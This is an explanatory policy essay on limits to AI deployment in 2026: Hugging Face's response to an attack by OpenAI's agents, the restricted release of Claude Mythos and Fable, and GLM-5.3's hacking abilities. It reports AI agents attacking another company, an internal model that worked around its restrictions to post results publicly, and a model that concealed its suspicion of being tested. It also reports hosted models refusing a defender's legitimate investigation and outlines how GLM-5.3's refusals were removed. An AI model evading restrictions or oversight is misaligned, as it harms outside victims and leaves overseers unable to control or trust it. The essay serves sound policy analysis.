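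Hugging Face noticed the intrusion partly because it uses language models to sort its security alerts. Its staff then tried to use leading hosted models to analyze the log and reconstruct the attack. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests, which had to include real attack commands. An investigator who asks what a piece of malicious code does sends much the same text as an attacker who wants to improve it.

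The team instead ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on the company's own machines. The work took hours, and Hugging Face says it would usually take days. Because the model ran locally, the team also didn't have to send the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. Hugging Face recommends that other defenders choose and test such a model before they need one.

Restrictions on hosted models can therefore hinder the victim of an attack, as they did here. The safeguards meant for customers delayed Hugging Face's investigation, while the attacking agents had run with reduced restrictions inside OpenAI. Using the open-weight model instead limited the delay. Hugging Face did not say how much time it lost to the refusals, but the speed of its eventual analysis suggests that it was not much. A small firm without suitable hardware, or without staff who can run a large model, would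 have been worse off.

The incident does not show that the safeguards do more harm than good. Hugging Face wrote that its experience was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models." When a refusal stops an attack, there is usually no incident to report, so the safeguards' benefits are much harder to count than their harms. The incident also provides no evidence of how many criminals use GLM-5.2, because the attackers were OpenAI's models, not criminals, and did not use it.

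Hugging Face's experience also did not prove that defenders need open weights. The refusals depended on what the requests contained, and a provider can make exceptions for customers whose identity it has checked. OpenAI did this for Hugging Face after the attack by adding it to a program that gives approved defenders fuller access. Arranging that access in advance would have avoided much of the problem, though Hugging Face would still have had to send sensitive data to an outside company. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded more broadly that safety requires "broad access to AI for every defender, everywhere." Hugging Face's business depends on open models, which is a reason to give his general conclusion less weight, but not a reason to doubt the account of what happened.

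### Gradual release or secrecy

If the most dangerous use of a model can take place before release, releasing models sooner might seem safer, because more people could find their faults. OpenAI has long made a version of this argument. Its *Planning for AGI and beyond* holds that a gradual transition to powerful AI gives people and institutions time to understand it, adapt the economy and pass regulations. Its *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that if AI improves step by step, developers learn how to make each system safe from the way people use the one before, and "deployment aids rather than opposes safety."

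Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, objected to that second statement when it appeared. Fortune (2025) reported that he thought it subtly favored releasing models unless there was incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger. Under such a standard, models would be tested for danger through public use.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 20, 2026) describes a model built to work for very long periods. The model had been told to post its results only on the company's Slack, but it spent an hour finding a way around its restrictions and also posted the results on a public website. OpenAI suspended access to the model, turned the failures it had seen into new tests, and added a monitor that reviews whole sequences of actions rather than each action separately. It then restored access. The company wrote that this had reinforced the value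 of iterative deployment, its term for gradual release.

But the people using that model were OpenAI's own staff. The example supports starting with a small group, watching closely and being ready to stop, all of which a company can do without releasing anything. It also shows the limits of learning this way, because on the day OpenAI published the post, its investigators were connecting a different internal model to the Hugging Face attack.

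The opposing argument is that releases make the race worse. A launch shows rivals and investors what is possible, as ChatGPT's did, and gives competitors a model to use and copy. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies may stop releasing their most advanced systems, or information about them, which would selectively "cool" the race.

They do not recommend this, and most of their report is about what could go wrong when models are used only inside the company that built them. A company has less reason to make a model safe when it has no customers to lose. Safeguards often reduce what a model can do, so companies are under pressure to weaken them for internal use. An internal model may also have access to the company's code, computers and research secrets. The company furthest ahead can use its unreleased models to speed up its own research. Secrecy therefore removes one incentive to hurry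 but leaves the larger one, the advantage of getting there first. Rivals who cannot see how far ahead the leader is might hurry more.

In April 2025, Stix and colleagues had almost no public evidence about internal safeguards and called their concerns speculative. They expected companies to discover many safety problems in internal models only after something failed. The July attack closely fits that expectation.

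It is less clear that public release would have revealed the problem sooner. One of OpenAI's teams had seen the warning signs in late May, but OpenAI did not act on them, and the people who handled the security incident on July 5 did not understand their significance. *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* (Jackson and Ford, 2026) lists several similar missed chances. The public found out because the agents had attacked another company, which detected them and published what it found. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside victim to disclose the attack. Alexander asks how many similar incidents have gone unreported.

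Outsiders can learn about internal models without being able to use them. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that drug companies must give the US regulator detailed plans before and during trials, long before a drug goes on sale. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) proposes specific information about internal models that developers should report, some publicly and some only to regulators. Stix and colleagues also propose that companies test models for hidden scheming before staff use them and limit which employees get access. Confidential reports would reveal much less to rivals than a launch does. But they would not give the public any experience of the technology, and a regulator with a few dozen specialists would miss faults that millions of users would find.

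Disclosure slowed OpenAI down for a while. In August the company said that it had paused some training for two weeks, its first pause over safety, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). The pause was partly a response to the attack, but OpenAI had also concluded that Astra, an unreleased model that was not involved in the attack, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a finding that required a pause under its own policy. At the end of August its largest planned training run was still on hold.

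Anthropic said that its safeguards prevented behavior that might call for such a pause, and neither company stopped development altogether. Anthony Aguirre, head of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, told Axios that keeping humans in charge would take more than "a unilateral temporary pause."

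## The restricted release of Claude Mythos and Fable

Three months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Mythos Preview was too good at hacking to sell to the public. It offered the model only to a few dozen organizations that maintain important software, so that they could fix flaws before attackers had a similar model. In June the US government went further and briefly cut off every customer. Both measures limited deployment access, so they show what such limits can do against misuse and whether they affect misalignment or the pace of AI progress.

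### Who had access, and when

Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) announced the restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. The first users included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, along with more than 40 other organizations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million of free use and said it did not plan to make the model generally available.

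On June 9 Anthropic launched a successor in two versions built on the same model. It gave Claude Mythos 5 to the Glasswing partners and released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that screen for dangerous requests. When a classifier flags a request about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers it instead. This happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

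Three days later the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to keep both models from all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), this included its own foreign employees. Anthropic said in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it switched the models off for everyone because it could not reliably check customers' nationality in real time.

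| Date in 2026 | Event | Which customers could use the full hacking abilities |
|---|---|---|
| April 7 | Anthropic announces Project Glasswing | About 50 organizations |
| June 2 | Anthropic extends the project to about 150 more | The first 50, and new ones as they qualify |
| June 9 | Anthropic launches Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Glasswing partners |
| June 12 | Commerce Department bars foreign nationals | None for Mythos 5 |
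| June 26 | Commerce Department approves a list of users | Organizations on the list |
| June 30 | Commerce Department withdraws the controls | A set of US organizations, with more to follow |
| October 6 | Anthropic opens three tiers of access | Security professionals who qualify |

Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* describes much the same arrangement as in June. Vetted organizations can apply for Mythos 5.2, and everyone else can use Fable 5.2, the same model with its safeguards on.

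### Which risk each reason named

Anthropic's reason for restricting Mythos in April was the risk of misuse. It expected similar hacking abilities to spread before long to people who would not use them safely, with possibly severe consequences for economies and national security. In the model's system card, which describes its abilities and risks, Anthropic attributed the decision to the model's large increase in capabilities. The company's safety policy had not required the restriction.

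The June classifiers for hacking and biology also address misuse. The distillation classifier partly limits development, since it is meant to stop competitors from training near-frontier models on Fable's answers. It also addresses misuse, because Anthropic worried that somebody would then release those models without safeguards.

Fable had another limit, which Anthropic initially hid from users. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reports that the model gave weaker answers to requests about cutting-edge AI development, such as building the infrastructure to train large models. Anthropic estimated that this affected 0.03% of traffic and said it would avoid "accelerating the actors most willing to violate these terms." After researchers protested for a day, Anthropic apologized and made the limit visible.

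This is the only stated reason in the episode that concerns the speed of AI development. It resembles the progress claim put into practice, because Anthropic was selling general use of a model while withholding the model's help with building others. Such a restriction is possible only with hosted access, since anyone who downloads the weights can use them for frontier research as well as ordinary programming. It also works only if a classifier can distinguish the two.

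The government's reasons again concerned misuse, mainly by foreign states. An administration official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that another company claimed to have jailbroken Mythos, or found a way around its safeguards. The official said the government had tried to get Anthropic to pause the release, and wanted the model locked down until the government's own national security systems were better protected. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* notes that the order relied on a rule about military-intelligence uses in particular countries, but did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick lifted the controls, he referred to "diversion risks", the danger that an export reaches a forbidden user (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*).

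The claimed jailbreak came from researchers at Amazon, who had prompted Fable to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic says every model it tested could write the same demonstration, including Kimi K2.7 and its own small, old Haiku 4.5. If so, switching Fable off did not deprive attackers of any ability the report described. Anthropic had a large financial stake in that conclusion, and the order gave no details that would let outsiders check it. The company still trained a new classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but raises more false alarms during ordinary programming.

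These reasons do not include the risk that the model might pursue goals of its own. The classifiers filter requests and answers but do not change any goals the model may have learned. In its own tests, Anthropic found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, similar to that of Opus 4.8, and it expected the same of Fable because the two are the same model.

### What the selected users did

Anthropic reported that by May 22, it and its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws in important software. Mozilla found and fixed 271 in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found with an older Claude model in an earlier version. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose maintainers are often volunteers. The maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious flaws it had reported to them. Some asked Anthropic to slow down because they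 needed more time to write fixes.

A security company's later count suggests that this bottleneck persisted. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that after nearly five months Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings but marked only 202 as fixed in its public ledger. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, and Garrity could not reconcile the two figures. Garrity also found that Claude overrated the severity of the flaws. Among flaws rated by both Claude and the software's maintainers, Claude rated 91.5% as serious, while the maintainers rated 51.3% as serious.

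These counts leave out most of what the partners fixed in their own products, where a company doesn't have to persuade a volunteer to act. In three weeks, businesses patched more than 2,100 flaws with Opus 4.7, which was already on general sale, so the restricted model may not have produced the most protection. Many organizations were limited by how few people they had to check and install fixes.

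The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, calls it simply untrue that Mythos finds flaws better than other models do, and criticizes Anthropic for withholding the details. His claim about the model seems too strong, since Mythos Preview was the first to complete both of the UK AI Security Institute's simulated attacks from start to finish, and the outside security company XBOW called it a significant advance at exploiting websites. But his criticism about the missing details is fair, and the Firefox comparison is not controlled, since it involves two versions of the browser. If other models are nearly as good, the restricted release withheld little from attackers.

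### Whom withholding delays

A restriction delays only people who cannot get something similar elsewhere. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this mathematically. While a developer withholds its model, other groups look for substitutes. They might steal weights, distill a hosted model, buy access through a reseller or wait for a foreign release. Skilled adversaries find an adequate substitute at a constant yearly rate *s*, and defenders at a constant yearly rate *d*. The fraction of adversaries still without a substitute after *t* years is therefore exp(−*st*).

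Publishing the withheld model helps only those who still lack a substitute. If the ability is worth *q* to someone who has it, release adds on average

*q* × exp(−*st*) for skilled adversaries and *q* × exp(−*dt*) for defenders.

Commey's baseline rates are 0.95 for adversaries and 0.70 for defenders. Adversaries are faster because they can break laws and often have more money than, say, a hospital's security team. After one year the figures are:

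| Group | Average wait for a substitute | Share that has one after a year | Ability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skilled adversaries | 1.05 years | 61% | 0.39*q* |
| Defenders | 1.43 years | 50% | 0.50*q* |
| Casual attackers | Very long | Almost none | Nearly *q* |

Release therefore helps the average defender more than the average skilled adversary, but it helps casual attackers most, because they would never have stolen weights or trained a model. If a unit of ability does as much good in a defender's hands as it does harm in a skilled adversary's, release has a net benefit of 0.11*q* across those two groups. The harm from casual attackers outweighs that benefit if the same unit does more than about 11% as much harm in their hands, as a group, as in a skilled adversary's.

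The comparison between defenders and skilled adversaries could also change. If the ability is more than 1.28 times as useful for attack as for defense, release after a year helps adversaries more than defenders, despite the adversaries' head start. If defenders find substitutes faster, adversaries can gain far more than defenders. With *s* at 0.2 and *d* at 1.5, Commey calculates a gain of 0.82*q* for adversaries and 0.22*q* for defenders. Another drawback is that published weights can never be recalled.

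Commey calls the baseline rates illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones. In a fuller simulation, Commey compared four policies across 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Publishing weights with safeguards was best in 44% of them; giving defenders early access before publication, in 31%; permanent control, in 18%; and publishing with minimal restrictions, in 7%. These percentages are not the probabilities that each policy is best. When Commey let the assumptions vary more widely, the share for permanent control rose to 32%.

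In Commey's model, release means publishing weights, which Anthropic never proposed for Mythos. Fable's classifiers blocked hacking requests, so launching it gave casual attackers much less than *q* of hacking ability, but it also gave little to defenders excluded from Mythos. Anthropic's later decisions to admit more organizations and let security professionals apply make more sense in this model than either extreme. Each vetted defender who would otherwise have waited for a substitute gains the full ability, and casual attackers gain nothing unless they get through the vetting.

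Vetting does more harm the longer it takes. Hosted models refused Hugging Face's requests for help during an attack, and a defender in that position cannot wait weeks for an application to be reviewed.

### Do defenders finish in time?

Early access helps a defender only if the defender turns it into protection before adversaries find a substitute and before the public gets the model. Commey also works out the chance of this. Let *m* be the yearly rate at which selected defenders finish deploying protection, and *T* the number of years until public release. At any time *t*, the chance per year that a defender finishes at that moment is *m* × exp(−*mt*), and the chance that adversaries still have no substitute is exp(−*st*). Adding up the product of the two from the start until *T* gives

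chance of protection in time = *m* / (*m* + *s*) × (1 − exp(−(*m* + *s*) × *T*))

Suppose *m* = 2 (an average of six months to deploy protection), *s* = 0.95, and public release comes after half a year. The first factor is then 0.68 and the second is 0.77, so the chance is about 52%. Waiting longer before release raises it only to 68%, because adversaries keep finding substitutes in the meantime.

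| Average time to deploy protection | Chance with release after six months | Chance with no public release |
|---|---|---|
| Two years (*m* = 0.5) | 18% | 34% |
| Six months (*m* = 2) | 52% | 68% |
| About five months (*m* = 2.5, Commey's baseline) | 60% | 72% |
| Two weeks (*m* = 26) | 96% | 96% |

Anthropic reported that serious flaws found by Mythos Preview took two weeks to patch on average. That is much too optimistic for the whole process, which also includes checking the finding, reporting it and getting users to install the update. Garrity's figures suggest a far slower process. If all 26,153 findings needed fixing and maintainers fixed 421 of them in five months, *m* would be about 0.04, and only 4% would be fixed in time even if Anthropic never released the model. This is too pessimistic, since some findings were false alarms or trivial, others were recent, and the count omits the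 partners' own software. The true values probably differ enormously between a company like Mozilla and a volunteer project with one maintainer.

Most of those who are slow would benefit more from extra staff to check and install fixes than from another six months of secrecy. In the table, cutting deployment time from two years to six months raises the chance from 18% to 52%, whereas postponing release forever raises it only to 34%.

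The calculation also assumes that none of the selected users leaks access. In April, Fortune (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that an unauthorized group had been using Mythos Preview since its release. One member worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group used previously leaked information to guess where the model was. The group reportedly did not use the model for attacks, but a malicious group could have, and every organization that Anthropic adds gives attackers another possible way in.

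Fable's launch did not end the early-access period that *T* is meant to measure, because the public got the model without its hacking abilities. A serious jailbreak would have ended it. At launch, nobody had found a universal jailbreak, which would unlock a wide range of dangerous abilities, though the UK AI Security Institute had made progress toward one in brief testing. Another company could also end the early-access period by releasing an equally capable model, including one that anyone can download.

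### Buying time or stopping the spread

Before Mythos existed, Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, argued in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that nobody can indefinitely keep a dangerous ability from spreading. She distinguished policies aimed at the frontier from those aimed at a fixed ability. Training the best model gets more expensive over time, so a government can look for the few projects large enough to do it. But reaching any given ability gets cheaper, so a government worried that an AI could help a novice attack a power grid has to watch smaller and smaller actors, until it is monitoring people with one powerful chip at home.

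Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear bomb takes less uranium every year. Inspectors would start with enrichment plants and end up investigating anyone with enough soil. The controls would become more invasive as they became less effective. An ability that costs $1 billion to train today would cost $1 million in four or five years, according to the estimates of training efficiency used for chip controls.

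Instead, Toner proposes treating the time between when a new ability appears at the frontier and when it becomes widely available as an "adaptation buffer." Society would use it to educate operators of critical infrastructure, build defensive tools and plan for recovery. Toner supports limited delays to lengthen this period, and Project Glasswing is close to what the essay describes. The software developer Simon Willison, who was not among the selected users, also thought giving trusted teams extra time was a reasonable trade-off.

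Toner and the supporters of Glasswing therefore disagree less than the essay's title suggests. Toner judges a restriction by what defenders accomplish while it lasts. By that standard, a few hundred fixes to open-source software in five months is a poor result, even if the partners did much better with their own products. Toner concedes that the buffer might be too short if AI advances very quickly.

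The argument leaves out the risk that AI systems take over, and Toner is less confident that society could adapt to that. Toner considers it more practical to limit the number of actors who can train frontier models, because such training takes enormous computing clusters. This fits Cottier's preference for limits on development when the danger is misalignment. It also weakens the alternative that the risk claim leaves open, that limits on use are the better tool against misuse, since any advantage they have lasts only until the ability becomes cheap.

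### The power to decide who gets in

When access to a model is restricted, someone has to decide who can still use it. *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* (2026), from the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, objects that access controls concentrate power over AI in a few companies and government agencies. It also argues that they draw money and attention away from making software more resilient, and notes that the administration had proposed cutting $700 million from the main US civilian cybersecurity agency. Countries that saw the United States switch off a model for all foreigners might decide to rely on Chinese models.

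The June order illustrates the first objection. The government sent it to one company without warning, soon after a public clash with that company over military use of Claude. A senior Commerce official told Congress in July that other agencies had not reviewed the order and that no such review was required, according to S&P Global (2026). Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that even when the department readmitted some users, Lutnick reserved the right to change the list "at any time." Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners.

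The order's legal basis was also doubtful. The essay in the Harvard Law Review argues that treating hosted access as an export is hard to justify, because the Commerce Department had long classified cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. The department might reply that customers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, but the essay points out that the department's rules do not treat software as revealing its source code merely because someone could reconstruct the code with great effort.

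Companies can abuse such power as well. Commey observes that restricted access protects a developer's revenue and its customers' dependence on it, whether or not it makes anyone safer. Goldman reports that Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, thought the hidden research limit strengthened the case that AI safety was an excuse for monopoly. In Glasswing's favor, Anthropic provided a great deal of use for free and admitted Google, one of its closest competitors.

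Stimson's point about money is weaker. Sending Anthropic a letter cost the government almost nothing, and withdrawing it did not restore the cybersecurity agency's budget. A government can restrict a model for two months and pay for patching at the same time. Stimson accepts that a temporary restriction may have been right for the first model of this kind, and objects mainly to making such restrictions routine.

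The decision whether to withhold a model should still take concentrated power into account. Commey's baseline includes a large one-time harm from publishing weights but sets the corresponding harm from control, which would cover political capture or a sudden cutoff, at zero. When Commey varies the harm from control, permanent control is the best policy in about 26% of cases at the low end of the range and 13% at the high end. Anyone who thinks the June order was an abuse should use a figure well above zero. Anthropic did not object in principle to the government having the power to stop a dangerous release, but it wanted a transparent process set out in law. Such a process would reduce the harm from control while preserving that power.

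### What Anthropic kept for itself

Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the first announcement and fifteen weeks before the public got Fable. In its risk report on the model, Anthropic said it used the model heavily in-house to write code and generate data. *Excerpts and notes on Mythos model card* quotes the company as saying it often gave the model more powerful tools than it gave earlier models and checked on it less frequently.

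Keeping the model from customers did not reduce the risk that it would misbehave inside Anthropic. To address that risk, Anthropic introduced a 24-hour review of the model's alignment before letting agents based on it work more widely inside the company, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. Nearly all the severe incidents that Anthropic reported had involved earlier internal versions. Such a review may still miss problems. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that in about 29% of transcripts from behavioral tests, the model suspected it was being tested but did not write this in its reasoning. If a model behaves well because it suspects a test, its behavior is weaker evidence of how it will behave at work.

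This supports reading the risk claim to mean that limits on deployment do less against misalignment than against misuse. The restricted release kept a dangerous tool from many possible attackers, at least for a while. It reduced the risk from misalignment only by limiting how many outside organizations gave the model access to their systems, and Anthropic was giving the model broad access to its own systems at the time.

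Withholding Mythos from the public also did not prevent AI from speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's estimate that the company was improving its models about twice as fast covers the months when the public could not use Mythos. Goldman reports that Jeremy Howard, who leads the nonprofit research group Fast AI, objected to the hidden limit in Fable because Anthropic let itself use its best model for frontier research while weakening the model for others who tried. He argued that the frontier would keep advancing and the imbalance of power would grow.

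Howard is right about the direction of the effect, though the limit probably held back smaller developers more than Anthropic's closest rivals. Withholding Mythos could also have slowed Anthropic by costing it two months of sales of its best model. But Fortune (2026) reported in June that a recent funding round had valued the company at $965 billion. Investors evidently did not need Mythos to be on general sale to value Anthropic that highly, although they may have expected it to be soon.

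The June 12 order differed in that it restricted the developer's own staff. It barred Anthropic's foreign employees from using Mythos 5 until June 26 and Fable 5 until June 30. If it had taken all AI help away from the whole research staff for the 14 days until Mythos 5 came back, and AI was multiplying their progress by 1.6, as METR's main estimate implies, Anthropic would have lost about five days of progress at its usual pace. That is an upper limit. The real loss must have been much smaller, since the order applied only to foreign staff, who could still use Opus 4.8. If the same rule had lasted a year and covered every new model, it could have slowed a leading developer without cutting off any customers.

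## GLM-5.3 and dangerous abilities in downloadable models

Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 because it expected other models to become as good at hacking soon. Z.AI, the Chinese company whose GLM-5.2 helped Hugging Face investigate the July attack, launched GLM-5.3 on August 14. It published the weights on August 25 under a license that lets almost anyone use them freely, according to noze's *GLM-5.3*. On September 29, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) said that the models the company had warned about "have now arrived."

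### What the tests found

An exploit is code that uses a flaw in a program to make the program do something its owner did not intend. Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on two sets of tasks. In ExploitBench, a model must build complete exploits for known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. In the other set, it must take full control of open-source programs. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) reports the results and those of CAISI, the US government's testing center, which had published its own assessment 12 days earlier. Baptista and Chen report the scores Z.AI announced at launch.

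| Tester | Test | GLM-5.3 | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | ExploitBench | 50 of 410 attempts | Mythos Preview: 56 of 410 |
| Anthropic | Control of open-source programs | 4% of 100 tasks | Mythos Preview: 6%; GLM-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6: 0% |
| CAISI | ExploitBench | 61.1% | Best US score: 100% |
| CAISI | ExploitGym | 9.4% | Best US score: 44.4% |
| Z.AI | ExploitBench | 54.4% | Mythos 5: 78.0% |
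| Z.AI | CyberGym (finding flaws) | 84.5% | Mythos 5: 83.8% |

GLM-5.3's ExploitBench score ranges from 12% to 61% partly because the testers counted differently. Anthropic counted only complete exploits and included every attempt, while CAISI took the best of three attempts and gave partial credit. Anthropic found GLM-5.3 nearly as good as Mythos Preview, which was then more than five months old, while CAISI put it about four months behind the best American models. Both findings can be right, since a model that matches April's best in August is four or five months behind.

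Anthropic concluded from the second set of tasks that GLM-5.3 had crossed a threshold, because the two older models solved none of them. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if two equally good models solved four tasks between them, one model would solve all four by chance about one time in eight.

Remembering code from training can also inflate a model's test results. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular, in which the model had to find flaws that researchers had deliberately added to open-source programs. GLM-5.3's memory of code from its training contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Closed models also rely on remembered code, so this may not distort comparisons between models, but it can make all of them look better at finding flaws in unfamiliar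 software than they are.

The results of Anthropic's less formal sessions are harder to explain as memorization. One researcher had GLM-5.3 work on a popular browser for a day, with less than an hour of the researcher's attention. It found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer. In another session, the smaller GLM-5.3-Flash turned a known Chrome flaw into a working attack in eight hours, with 20 minutes of human help. At Z.AI's prices, the run would have cost $20.40. These are single successes by expert users, so they don't show how often a less skilled attacker would succeed.

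Irregular also gave the model 13 simulated attacks that each required several dependent steps. GLM-5.3 refused none of them and completed three at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. The evidence supports Anthropic's main finding that a downloadable model can now do some serious hacking with little supervision, but it does not show that GLM-5.3 was as good as the best restricted models of the time.

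### What Z.AI gave up on August 25

*China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Anthropic’s Mythos 5 in Cyber Defence* (2026) reports that Z.AI said it had systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and had trained GLM-5.3 to reject malicious tasks. Of these protections, only the trained refusals come with the downloaded weights. Screening and monitoring protect a service that Z.AI runs, and someone who runs the downloaded model can leave them out.

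Those refusals are easy to get around. In a simulated setting, Anthropic tried three approaches 50 times each, and GLM-5.3 complied in 64%, 92% and 100% of attempts. The first approach gave the model a false story about the purpose of the work, which did not work on Claude. The other two require more control over a model than Anthropic's API allows. The most thorough approach changed the model's weights to remove its tendency to refuse. This cost Anthropic about $4,400 in computing, and the company estimated that an experienced team could do it for $1,200. The altered model refused 2 to 12% of clearly harmful requests, down from more than 90%, and was no worse at science questions. Other people had put modified versions online within days of the release.

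A provider that keeps the weights can respond when its safeguards fail. When Amazon's researchers got around Fable's safeguards in June, Anthropic trained a new classifier and applied it to every customer. Z.AI can improve its own service in the same way, but it can't update copies of GLM-5.3 on other people's machines or cut off the people who run them. It also can't see how people use those copies, so it can't learn from attempts at misuse or warn the victims.

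It also cannot recall the model. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* gives the example of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator that turned out to be able to produce child sexual abuse material. The model's hosts eventually took it down, but copies kept circulating.

GLM-5.3 is too large for a laptop and needs data-center hardware, which leaves one point of control. A company that rents out chips could check its customers or cut them off. But it would have to spot a much smaller job than a frontier training run, and a criminal could move to another company or country. The American rule of November 2026 covers the rental of roughly 760 H100 chips or more to Chinese companies, and running one copy of a model takes only a small fraction of that number.

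Researchers are looking for safeguards that still work after a model is released. They can leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model has less dangerous ability to unlock, or try to make the model resist harmful retraining. Newsroom America's *Anthropic Warns Z.ai's GLM-5.3 Poses Cyberattack Risk* (2026) mentions a recent paper that found that no current method withstands every kind of tampering. Leaving out data also seems poorly suited to preventing hacking, since a model needs much of the same knowledge to write secure software.

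### Anthropic's interest and the replies

Anthropic profits if people believe that powerful models are safer behind an API. It does not publish its own weights, GLM-5.3 is a cheap competitor, and the study ends by asking governments to test that model's successors. Vonk, who usually argues for models that people run themselves, thinks the concern may be real as well as convenient for Anthropic. The conflict of interest is less worrying for the claims about ability, because CAISI does not sell models and reached a similar, somewhat lower estimate. But CAISI belongs to a government that is trying to hold back Chinese AI, so it is not entirely neutral either.

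The claim that GLM-5.3 was released "without meaningful safeguards" is more open to dispute. Z.AI planned to delay the release by two weeks to finish safety work, but published the weights three days early. A researcher at Concordia AI, a consultancy in Beijing, believed this was the first time a Chinese laboratory had publicly justified such a delay on safety grounds. Z.AI also gave selected security partners access to the model in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Anthropic's study does not mention the delay. Still, the safeguards did not hold for long, and how well they hold is what matters after release.

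The delay was also too short to achieve much. Under the same assumptions that gave selected defenders a 52% chance of finishing their protection during a six-month wait, Commey's formula gives them about a 6% chance in 11 days. Anthropic's Glasswing partners had been able to use a comparable model since April, so GLM-5.3's release surprised them much less than it did everyone else.

By Z.AI's own numbers, GLM-5.3 is level with Mythos 5 at finding flaws in software but far behind it at turning them into attacks. This supports part of Z.AI's case that the model is useful for defense, since a hospital or a small software company that wants to check its own code mainly needs to find flaws. Fasano and colleagues accept that defenders can benefit too.

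Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wants the United States to produce more open models, and opposes the caution of Anthropic's Dario Amodei. He also has commercial reasons, because companies that run downloaded models need chips. In July, the month before GLM-5.3 came out, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Meta and more than a hundred other companies signed an open letter supporting open weights. Anthropic did not sign, and said it supported open models "that don't have dangerous capabilities." Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten that the industry expected open models to have dangerous hacking abilities within a year, and that the letter did not say what should happen then.

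Nathan Lambert, who had doubted that AI-assisted research would lead to a sudden takeoff, was skeptical of the alarm over GLM-5.3. He observed that by October 6, six weeks after the release, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thought this weakened the case for banning open models. It weakens the case only slightly, because an attacker who runs the model privately leaves no record with a provider. Suppose you thought there was a 50% chance that criminals had used GLM-5.3 in a serious attack by then, and a 20% chance that investigators would have publicly traced such an attack to the model. Hearing of no such case should lower your estimate from 50% to about 44%.

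### Marginal risk

Lambert's argument focuses on the marginal risk of releasing GLM-5.3, which is the harm the release adds beyond what people could already cause with existing models, search engines and other tools. A criminal who can get the same help elsewhere gains little from downloading another model, even if that model looks dangerous on its own.

How much GLM-5.3 adds to an attacker's abilities depends on what the attacker could have used instead, at a similar cost and with a similar risk of getting caught. It adds nothing for someone who can use Mythos without safeguards, but hardly any criminals can, so the best closed models should not count as substitutes while their safeguards work. It adds more for someone whose alternative was GLM-5.2, which scored zero on Anthropic's second test. Moonshot had published Kimi K3 a month earlier, but CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable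 open-weight model released to date, so it probably added something even for people who had K3.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that a series of small increases in marginal risk from open-weight models can add up to a large one. Suppose each new model makes serious attacks 10% more common than they were with the models already available. Every developer can truthfully say that its release adds little, but after ten releases, serious attacks are 2.6 times as common. Because nobody can withdraw the earlier models, each release also raises the baseline for judging the next.

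A developer or government that wants to avoid this has to measure from a fixed point, such as what attackers could do in 2024, or set an absolute limit on a downloadable model's abilities. But once a rival has published a model above the limit, the rule still requires developers to hold back equivalent models, even though doing so protects almost nobody.

A defender that already has GLM-5.2, such as a hospital, also gains only what GLM-5.3 adds. Marginal risk alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to release a model, because a small added harm may come with an even smaller added benefit.

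### Could a downloaded model take over?

The danger discussed so far is misuse, which the risk claim says is the main danger that limits on deployment can prevent. If open weights also increase the risk that AI systems take control from people, that would count against the claim, because withholding weights is a limit on deployment and would reduce that risk too.

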